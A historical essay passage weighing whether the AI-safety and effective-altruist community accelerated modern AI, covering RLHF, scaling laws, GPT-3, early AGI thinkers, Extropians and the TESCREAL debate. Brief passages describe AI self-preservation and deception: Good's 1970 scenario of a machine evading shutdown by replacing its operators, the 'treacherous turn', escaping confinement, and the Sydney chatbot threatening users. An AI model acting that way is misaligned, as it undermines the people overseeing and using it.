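Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues (2024) took a more anthropological approach. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how people worried about AI risk form and spread their beliefs, drawing on web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community, in which recruitment and research reinforce each other, and that its members now work throughout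 the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to reduce the risks from AI and takes a job building language models. They say that this approximates a real career path, and Gabe's history confirms it, but their method doesn't show how many people have followed that path.

In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview with several critics of the movement, Ahmed described two things that make it hard to count the people and projects connected to effective altruism. People wearing effective-altruist merchandise would tell her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." She and her colleagues had also seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's connection to the movement. Émile Torres, another of the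 critics interviewed, thinks the labs came directly out of these ideologies, but said that many people at the companies don't share them or don't know about them. Torres has contacts at DeepMind who work on specific technical problems and are critical of the whole worldview.

The lack of a headcount of community members in the labs matters less if a few people made the decisive technical contributions. The histories of the techniques behind current models are fairly well documented.

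### Where the basic methods came from

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, neuroscientists, psychologists and theoreticians introduced the first neural networks before the term "machine learning" existed. University researchers formalised backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and so how to adjust it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986, when Yudkowsky was a child.

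The next advance was faster training on graphics chips. Companies such as Nvidia developed these chips mainly for video games, but they do thousands of small calculations at once, and training a neural network consists largely of such calculations. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported training some networks up to 70 times faster on a graphics chip than on an ordinary processor. A group at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, had further success with the chips the following year. Shane Legg had earned his doctorate at IDSIA, but he studied the theory of machine intelligence and had already left. This weak link seems to be the closest one between the communities and the early work on graphics chips.

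In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. Each program could make five guesses per picture. All five were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures with their network, compared with 26.2% with the runner-up. The network, now called AlexNet, had 60 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned in under a week on two gaming chips. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI three years later and Hinton came to fear AI a decade later, but neither got the method from people worried about superintelligence. OpenAI wanted Sutskever because he had already done this kind of work.

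Eight researchers, nearly all at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017 to improve machine translation. Earlier language networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer passes information directly between words and can process them all at once during training, which suits graphics chips. None of the eight seems to have been involved in Yudkowsky's circle.

In 2018 Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI trained a transformer, which they called GPT, to predict the next word in thousands of books. They found that it could learn other language tasks with little extra training. The project had at least a financial link to these communities, because Open Philanthropy was then one of OpenAI's donors. But it needed only a few chips, and Transformer points out that a university laboratory could in theory have done the same.

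Yudkowsky did not come up with this method, and he doubted how far it could go. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not expected stacking more transformer layers to lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought such methods could. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. LessWrong users still argue about how much he doubted neural networks. One wrote that he thought they wouldn't work. Gwern Branwen, an essayist well known in the community, replied that Yudkowsky had thought they might someday work and be dangerous, but had not expected the early successes of the 2010s to lead to AGI.

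A reader who followed Yudkowsky's technical judgement in 2015 would not have risked a company on larger neural networks. Branwen, who wrote for many of the same readers, was collecting evidence that neural networks kept improving as they got larger. So some people in the community saw where the field was going, but they were relying on the machine learning literature rather than on Yudkowsky.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

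RLHF is the best example of a technique that someone from these communities developed because of their concerns. It addresses a weakness of models trained only to predict text. Given a question, such a model may answer it or write more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a score, such as the points in a video game. Nobody can write a formula that scores how helpful an answer is. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, had a program learn the score from people's choices. They first applied this to video games and simulated robots:

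1. The program tries things, and the researchers save short clips of its behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that fits these choices.
4. The first program trains to get high scores from the reward model, which produces new clips for people to compare.

The third step relies on a simple formula. If the reward model gives clips A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

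P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If the reward model gives two clips scores of 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose the first. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. The model can then score millions of clips that no person has seen.

The main discovery was that training a program with human judgements was cheap. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the American minimum wage. The idea was older. The researchers cited work from outside the movement to make superintelligence safe, including TAMER, an academic system in which people reward a program as it learns, and a formal framework for learning from preferences that appeared in the journal *Machine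 Learning* in 2012.

Paul Christiano, however, was close to the centre of that movement, as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Filan (2021) introduced him on a podcast as a researcher with a doctorate in learning theory who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and was an associate of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) says he had been writing about the approach since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't judge work they don't understand, and he wanted to study remedies such as giving the judges AI assistants. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training with expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested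 in what might go wrong with it later.

Christiano first considered simulating the human feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that using real people would be more persuasive. The project brought together safety-minded people from two rival labs. Christiano and Amodei wrote the paper with Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

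Applying RLHF to language took five more years:

- In mid-2017 Radford helped Christiano build a prototype with an older kind of language network, but the results weren't good enough to pursue.
- In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who also had safety reasons for wanting to work on language, started a larger team at OpenAI. It finished its first RLHF project in 2019.
- In 2020, after Irving had left for DeepMind, Christiano's team used the method to train models to summarise text. Christiano thought the result was nearly ready for use in products.
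- In early 2022 a separate team under Ryan Lowe published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.
- In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way on conversations.

Lowe's team added a step at the beginning, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that people had written to sample requests. Other people then ranked several answers to the same request, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards answers the reward model scored higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation model. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some of that improvement came from the imitation step, which isn't reinforcement learning, so Christiano's technique alone achieved less than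 the comparison suggests.

### Did RLHF bring modern AI forward?

henryaj calls Christiano and Amodei early effective altruists and describes RLHF as "essential for building the dangerous thing". The more detailed form of this charge is a debate of early 2023 between Christiano and Oliver Habryka, in the comments under Christiano's post.

Christiano first argued that RLHF had made little difference to progress, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and companies would have found RLHF themselves once it was worth money to them. He later added what he called a wild guess about the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought this work put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten. He guessed that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful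 AI closer by a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

Habryka was astonished to read this just after ChatGPT's success, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also recalled that people had defended RLHF work by saying it probably wouldn't happen otherwise, so he didn't think they could now say that somebody else would have done it. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to happen eventually, and had wanted it early so that researchers could start on the harder problems.

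They disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. Christiano gave more credit to the free, convenient chat window and to the public's ignorance of how good language models had become since 2020. Two OpenAI models from 2022 provide some evidence. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano thought text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But the two models may have differed in other ways, and average quality may not be the right comparison, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot also worries about how badly it behaves when provoked.

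That February Microsoft released a chatbot, Sydney, that insulted and threatened some of its users. Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as evidence that imitation was not an adequate substitute for RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since Google's LaMDA and text-davinci-002 lacked at least some of Sydney's faults even though they were trained without RLHF. One product can't settle the question, but Sydney makes Christiano's claim that imitation would have done nearly as well less certain.

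It is also unclear who else would have built RLHF. Christiano suggested John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety. He said he would be more impressed by an RLHF team at a company with no connection to Christiano's, but that apart from OpenAI, only Anthropic had an RLHF team when ChatGPT appeared. He overlooked Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from September 2022 trained with human feedback, but Irving was one of its senior authors. For more than two years after GPT-3, then, most of the people using RLHF on large language models had worked with Christiano or his colleagues. Others adopted the method quickly once ChatGPT had shown that it could make money, and Meta released chat models trained with RLHF in July 2023.

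The two men disagreed less about timing. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so another $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought this might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that AGI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go to people aiming directly at AGI. They were writing before most of that money arrived. Anthropic alone has since raised many times $10 billion, so that figure now looks far too low as an estimate of the investment ChatGPT prompted. But when ChatGPT came out, other companies were preparing their own language models, and GPT-4 was only months away.

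These estimates also measure different things. The figure of a few days is Christiano's guess about his own work, while the figure of weeks covers all of ChatGPT, including the chat window and the underlying model. Christiano complained that if people credited every event in AI as generously as Habryka did, the effects would add up to far more than the total. Another commenter pointed out that this isn't always a mistake, because if neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each is responsible for all of it.

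RLHF probably mattered more than the few days Christiano spent on it suggest, because it made chatbots safe enough for a cautious company to release and nobody outside his professional circle had it ready. It probably didn't make powerful AI arrive years earlier, because the human comparisons were cheap and companies could copy a published method in months. RLHF began as alignment research but succeeded as ordinary AI research. Navaie (2026) distinguishes the two in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, where alignment research has to show what a system will not do and ordinary research shows what it can do.

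Christiano thought his critics should have focused instead on the fact that safety-minded people had helped to train language models at all. He wrote that this was the best argument that those people had done harm.

### Scaling laws

Training a large model costs so much that a company wants to know beforehand how good it will be. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that they could predict this from a few numbers. They measured a model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. For models with enough data and training, they fitted the formula

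L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (apart from those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions) and N_c is a constant of about 88 trillion.

For example, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.60 for one of GPT-3's size. This means the probability the model typically gives to the correct next word, or piece of a word, rises from about 10% to about 20%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the returns as diminishing, since each doubling in size lowers the loss by only a few percent (about 5% by this formula).

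The returns diminish, but they are predictable, which would matter to an investor. Some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues measured held over a more than ten-million-fold range, and details of a network's design made little difference. They also recommended using ten times the computing power to train a model about 5.4 times as large on only about 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind researchers concluded in 2022 that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so OpenAI's advice on dividing a computing budget was an expensive mistake, but its basic finding that returns are predictable held up.

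Similar regularities had appeared in print more than two years earlier, from a company with no such interest in AI risk. Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, worked at the Chinese search company Baidu. They trained networks of different sizes on different quantities of data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In each case the error followed a power law,

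ε(m) ≈ α × m^β,

where ε is the error, m is the amount of training data, α is a constant and β is a negative number that determines how quickly the error falls. Theorists had mostly expected β to be −0.5 or −1. Hestness and colleagues found values between about −0.07 and −0.35, so doubling the data reduced the error by somewhere between 5% and 22%, not by the 29% or 50% that theory predicted.

Academic researchers were close behind. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) appeared four months before the OpenAI paper and offered a way to predict error from model size and data together. It criticised the Baidu work for showing that a power law existed without providing a tool to predict how a particular model would perform. Kaplan and colleagues then added computing power as a variable, went to much larger scales and turned the result into advice on how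 to allocate it. Several groups were working on the same problem, as is common in science, so without the OpenAI paper someone else would very likely have published something similar within a year or two.

The claim by henryaj that effective altruists as such worked out the scaling laws is also doubtful. Four of the paper's ten authors (Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei) went on to co-found Anthropic, but of these only Amodei has well-documented early ties to the movement. Kaplan, who led the research with McCandlish, was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University and a friend of Amodei's. Amodei had seen the benefits of scale before he joined OpenAI. He was first author of the paper on Deep Speech 2, a Baidu speech recogniser, and Hestness and colleagues cite its improvement with more data as a precedent for their study. His confidence in scale therefore came at least as much from work at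 a corporate speech laboratory as from effective altruism.

### Amodei's part in GPT-2 and GPT-3

The people at OpenAI who believed in scaling laws still had to persuade the company to spend money on scaling, and Amodei's influence is easier to see there. He worked with Radford on GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, and later led the research that produced GPT-3. Safety work gave him a reason to build larger models. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, reports that he joined Radford's project because he wanted a better model for RLHF. He told her in 2019 that he wanted one "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values".

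After GPT-2, Amodei came to think that scaling language models might be the fastest path to AGI. Microsoft was about to give OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best chips then available, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. According to Hao, whom henryaj quotes, Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train one model. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some argued that growing more gradually would be more scientific. Amodei thought OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but hold off on releasing the model, so that it would have time to make the model safe before competitors caught up.

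Amodei was not the only leader at OpenAI who wanted a larger GPT. Hao reports that Sutskever wanted to test his own belief in larger transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Of the four, only Amodei had long-standing ties to effective altruism, though Brockman admired Yudkowsky's essays. If Amodei had left in 2018, OpenAI would probably still have built a larger GPT, but perhaps with fewer chips and after more intermediate steps.

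His insistence may have produced a model as large as GPT-3 roughly eight months early. In the year after GPT-2, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft built language models with about 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, raising the record more than elevenfold. At that rate, someone would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in about January 2021, and OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Eight months could be too low, because the other companies were partly responding to GPT-2 and might have balked at spending millions of dollars on a training run.

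henryaj compares the episode with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb and urged colleagues to keep such findings secret. OpenAI did the opposite and published both the scaling laws and the method behind GPT-3. Secrecy about the scaling laws would have achieved little after Baidu's paper. Keeping GPT-3 quiet might have achieved more, since a working model is more convincing than a formula. At DeepMind, Hao writes, Irving had circulated a memo arguing for larger language models, but it was GPT-3 that convinced the lab to put more resources into them.

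### A small share of the field and a large share of its AGI believers

In 2026 LessWrong users again discussed how much the safety community had accelerated AI. One of them suggested that it had done a fairly small share of all the work on making AI more capable, but a considerably larger share of the work done by people who took AGI seriously. Most machine learning researchers in the 2010s did not take AGI seriously, which was why the community ended up helping to create the labs. Now that taking AGI seriously is common, this user expected each additional safety researcher to accelerate AI much less.

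Both halves of the claim can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 20,000 people worked on AI capabilities, 400 of them were trying to build AGI, and 200 of those 400 came from the safety community, the community would supply 1% of the field and half of the people trying to build AGI.

Another user objected that the first share was too low, because founding labs should count as capability work too, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made a huge part of the decade's progress. This user also thought that people who reason independently about advanced AI speed it up by working out what comes next, and that Anthropic had caught up with older labs partly because its staff took superintelligence more seriously than researchers elsewhere. If so, the community's ideas would be useful to a lab apart from any particular technique.

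The argument depends on whether few people believed in AGI or the belief was merely unfashionable. If few believed in it, the community's large share of the believers gave it unusual influence, because few others would have tried something like GPT-3. But a common origin would also explain the large share, even if the community influenced nobody. Sutskever and Radford, who did not come from the community, advanced language models at OpenAI and would still have been there if no effective altruists had joined.

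## Where did the ambition to build superhuman machines come from?

People were predicting superhuman machines, and worrying about them, more than a century before Yudkowsky was born. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and that people should destroy them all while they still could. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, put Butler at the start of a timeline of arguments about the danger of AI in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The timeline ends in 1993, seven years before the institute opened, and already includes many of the arguments the institute became known for.

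### From Turing to Kurzweil

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, expected machines to take control eventually. He wrote in 1951 that once machines started to think, it would probably not take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers".

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, suggested that the hardest step toward a superhuman machine was to build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard (Good, 1962). He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

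Good gave the argument its standard form three years later. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

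In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good already wanted somebody to build a superhuman machine, though he also had some fear of it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that human survival depends on building one early. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of the models that frontier labs train today.

Many of the first AI researchers shared the ambition. Muehlhauser (2016), by then at Open Philanthropy, read histories of the field and traced its best-known predictions to their sources. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". According to Hans Moravec, John McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine in a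 decade. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting one in three to eight years, but he said the reporter had made this up. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is more reliable. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% in 20 to 50 years.

AGI then lost respectability. Progress was slower than the pioneers had promised, the American and British governments cut funding, and researchers became careful about their predictions. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the next few decades. Investors got excited about AI again in the early 1980s, but mainly about "expert systems", programs that did one narrow job such as configuring orders for computers.

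Between the early 1970s and 2010, most AI researchers had stopped talking about building superhuman machines. This complicates the common-origin explanation, because if the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI inherited the ambition from an older culture, somebody had to keep it alive during those decades.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec conceded that intelligent machines threaten human existence but argued that people had little choice about building them. He expected that sooner or later a deadly virus would evolve or a large asteroid would hit the Earth, and he thought only a fast-growing, highly capable culture could hope to survive every such event.

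Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Minsky wrote an afterword for Vinge's novella *True Names*, so at least one of AI's founders took Vinge's fiction seriously. Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) begins with researchers who accidentally wake a hostile superintelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

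Vinge also thought that nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner such an advantage that a law against building thinking machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. He thought locking up a superintelligence would fail too, and asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly than they do. Safety rules built into the machine, he argued, would make it weaker than a rival without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Altman made a very similar argument in his first message to Musk about OpenAI. There is no sign that he took it from Vinge, and anyone thinking about an arms race could easily come up with it independently.

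Ray Kurzweil reached a much larger audience with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extrapolated the growth of computing power and concluded that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, and unlike Vinge, he was optimistic about it.

### The Extropians

The Extropians' mailing list, launched in 1991, brought some of these people together. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, quoting Wikipedia, lists Minsky, Kurzweil, Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Yudkowsky among its notable members. Their membership doesn't show how much any of them wrote or read there. The early record is also incomplete, because subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private and Muehlhauser could publish only the later ones.

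Newspapers treated the Extropians as a curiosity. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described their beliefs as a mix of Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, chaos theory, comic books, science fiction, freezing the dead and "assorted weird sciences", and noted that they had their own handshake. Max More, who led the movement, told The Observer (1995) that Extropianism was a "rational transhumanism". He wanted to privatise the air and expected people to acquire robot bodies.

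The list connected the teenage Yudkowsky with people who had been thinking about superhuman machines for decades, and some of his ideas developed there. Muehlhauser writes that its members proposed many important new ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel later worked out in public. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, traces rationalism, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and modern thinking about AI to the list.

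Bitcoin is an example of an important technology that people from the older culture helped produce without any help from the rationalist community. In a comment on a Roots of Progress newsletter, More said that the programmer Hal Finney and several other Extropians created it. This can't be proven, because Bitcoin's inventor used a pseudonym. But Finney received the first Bitcoin payment, and another Extropian, Wei Dai, had published a design for digital money in 1998, years before LessWrong existed. An AGI company was harder to start than a currency, which a few programmers could launch from home in their spare time. DeepMind needed investors who would wait twenty years, so believers in AGI had more use for an organisation that could introduce them to rich people.

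### What the rationalists added

Most of the rationalists' best-known arguments about AI have clear precedents in Muehlhauser's timeline. Several of the modern names for them come from Bostrom.

| Argument | Early version | Later name or development |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that follow a well-meant rule too literally could ruin human life | Jack Williamson, a story, 1947 | Bostrom's "perverse instantiation" |
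| A machine could design better machines, leading to a sudden jump in intelligence | Good, 1959 | "Hard takeoff" |
| An arms race could end with a single machine ruling the world | D. F. Jones, the novel *Colossus*, 1966 | Bostrom's "singleton" |
| A machine could hide its strength until it is able to attack | Thomas J. Ryan, a novel, 1977 | Bostrom's "treacherous turn" |
| People could not keep a superintelligence confined | Vinge, 1993 | Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments |

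Muehlhauser was looking for old texts that resembled what his colleagues believed, so the timeline doesn't show that they got these ideas from the texts. Few of them had probably read Ryan's novel about a computer worm that fakes its own death. When a commenter questioned whether the research had been worth the effort, Muehlhauser replied that it could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often others reach the same conclusions independently. Independent discovery weakens the claim that rationalists caused modern AI development as much as inheritance would. If novelists and statisticians kept arriving at these ideas separately, somebody would probably have arrived at them again without Yudkowsky.

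The rationalists' contribution was partly organisational. In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the necessary safeguards by 1980. He also explained why switching such a machine off might fail. The machine could recommend who its operators should be, see that they were well paid, choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. Thirty years later, Yudkowsky and his co-founders opened the Singularity Institute, which was very like the association Good had wanted.

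The rationalists also came to draw a different conclusion from the danger. Good and Moravec thought people needed superhuman machines to survive, and Vinge thought nobody could stop people from building them. Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast too, but during the early 2000s he came to believe that somebody had to work out how to give such a machine safe aims before anyone built one. Good had written in 1959 that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. Yudkowsky treated this as a technical problem that could occupy a whole field, and set about recruiting people to work on it.

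The wish to build superhuman machines, the belief that it was possible, and the idea that the first one would matter more than any other invention therefore did not originate with the rationalists. They contributed a research programme, an institution and a reason to delay building the machines.

### The TESCREAL dispute

Some critics think this whole tradition is a single ideology that drives the race to build AGI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, developed the argument with Émile Torres. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a singularity to bring about a much better world, and cosmists want humanity's successors to spread through the universe and transform it. Longtermists think the effects of our actions on the distant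 future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres concedes that Google and Microsoft want profits but argues that the ideologies are "no less integral" to the race to build AGI. In an academic paper, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the goal of AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. One link is Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

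Torres's evidence is mostly that the same people are linked to several of the seven ideologies. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one as a "TESCREAList", and gives Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk, Altman and Bankman-Fried as examples. This test is easy to pass because Torres describes Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on transhumanism, so a person with one set of beliefs about the future can qualify several times over. The overlap is real, but a common origin would also produce it.

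The dates are also a problem for Torres's argument. Torres says that longtermists were partly responsible for the founding of DeepMind, and cites Jaan Tallinn's investment. But Torres also says that effective altruists arrived at longtermism in the early 2010s, and DeepMind opened in 2010. Tallinn's fear of AI came from the Singularity Institute, which is good evidence that one organisation influenced him, but not that seven ideologies did.

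The bundle also includes people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of AGI, by force if necessary, while the investor Marc Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation. Their shared beliefs can explain why both men think AI matters so much, but not why Andreessen wants to hurry.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some assumptions. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI is one of the technologies that matter most. Brennan compares this to how American politics would look to a medieval peasant, who would hardly notice the quarrels between Republicans and Democrats but would notice that both parties think citizens should choose their leaders by voting and may criticise them afterwards. Brennan objects, however, that Torres confuses the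 premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people in it, and treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other galaxies.

Asterisk, which published Brennan's reply, was funded by Open Philanthropy, so the magazine had an interest in the dispute. The distinction is still a good one, and it weakens the claim that a movement is directing events, because people can share a premise without taking instructions from anybody. But even if Brennan's analogy holds, the premises could still be important or harmful. The belief that citizens should choose their rulers has had enormous effects, although no single party can take credit for them. Likewise, the belief that somebody will build AGI, and that it will matter more than anything else, could have led people to start companies even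 if the rationalists didn't cause them to believe it.

Torres's view is closer to the common-origin explanation than to the claim that Yudkowsky's community created modern AI. The subtitle of the Truthdig article refers to the "common origins" of AI's boosters and doomers, and Torres treats Yudkowsky and the company founders as products of the same tradition. Torres thinks this tradition pushes people towards AGI, but the common-origin explanation would also hold if the tradition merely attracted people who would have wanted to build AGI anyway.

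### Did science fiction supply the ambition?

If this culture's ambition has a particular source, science fiction is the obvious candidate. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) examines the appeal of the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks. His Culture novels, published from 1987, describe a rich and easy-going civilisation run by benevolent superintelligent machines called Minds. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and several heads of AI labs have praised the novels.

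The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan collected these public remarks and combined them with a close reading of the novels and of Silicon Valley's politics. The remarks are poor evidence of what the speakers wanted when they were young, because they date from 2015 or later, when most of the speakers were already running large technology companies. Banks was also a socialist who detested the very rich, so billionaires who love his books and ignore his politics are evidently choosing what to take from them.

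Boucher and McAvan describe the novels as an ideological "readymade", a finished picture of the future that a businessman can use to justify his plans. They don't claim that the novels determined what anyone did. On this view, the fiction may have affected how the founders explained their companies more than whether they started them.

The novelist Charles Stross argues in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction* that billionaires are trying to build what they read about as teenagers. He traces their reading back to *Amazing Stories*, a magazine that Hugo Gernsback launched in 1926. His examples include Musk's plan to colonise Mars and the $10 billion that Zuckerberg spent on the metaverse, a virtual world like the one in Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. The Zuckerberg example is the better evidence because the term "metaverse" came from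 the novel. AGI has no equally specific link to science fiction. AI researchers were trying to build general intelligence in the 1950s, and a novelist who wrote about thinking machines after that may have got the idea from them.

Ideas also went the other way. According to More, Stross said that the ideas in his novel *Accelerando*, which follows a family through a singularity, came from years of reading the Extropians' mailing list. *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), by the artist and researcher Dejan Grba, describes science fiction and technology as influencing each other. It reviews other scholars' work and reports no new data. Its most concrete evidence of influence is that some universities use science fiction to teach AI and computer science. This shows that teachers expect their students to enjoy it, but showing that it changes careers would require comparing those students with similar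 people who never read it.

Adam Becker, whose phrase "technological salvation" Newport borrowed, tells a longer history in *More Everything Forever* (2025). *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell's (2025) review of the book, summarises how Vinge in the 1990s, then Kurzweil and Yudkowsky in the 2000s, developed ideas that go back to Isaac Asimov and other writers of the 1930s to 1960s. Becker's book is about ideas rather than working technology, so it is better evidence of where the founders' hopes came from than of what made the machines possible.

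Henry Farrell, a political scientist, suggests that the ideas may have played a larger role, comparing them to Calvinist beliefs. The sociologist Max Weber argued that the Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, which helped build up the capital that modern industry depended on. Farrell suggests that dreams of immortality and endless wealth perhaps similarly led people to pay for AI models that would otherwise have looked speculative and far too expensive, but he immediately adds, "Perhaps not." The suggestion fits DeepMind, whose first investor had to accept a twenty-year plan with no product. It fits later AI investment less well, because by 2023 companies could see ChatGPT's sales and didn't need such dreams as a reason to invest.

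Farrell also compares AI's visionaries with the alchemists of Renaissance Prague, who hoped to make gold and live forever. But if the dream is four hundred years old, it can't explain why anyone founded an AGI company in 2010 rather than 1985. Something else had to change, such as the cost of computing or the number of rich people who shared the dream.

In *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, an interview with Kane, the historian Jill Lepore says that science fiction since the 1860s has included a fantasy of handing government over to machines. Her favourite example is E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live alone in cells, a machine supplies everything they need, and they die when it breaks down. Lepore points out that fiction nearly always presents such futures as nightmares, and she thinks technology leaders read a lot of science fiction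 but misread it.

She writes more about political power than about AGI, and old stories can only show that the idea was available. But if she is right that these leaders misread the stories, something must have made a nightmare attractive to them, perhaps temperament, engineering training, or the prospect of owning the machine.

### Why Yudkowsky and not Kurzweil?

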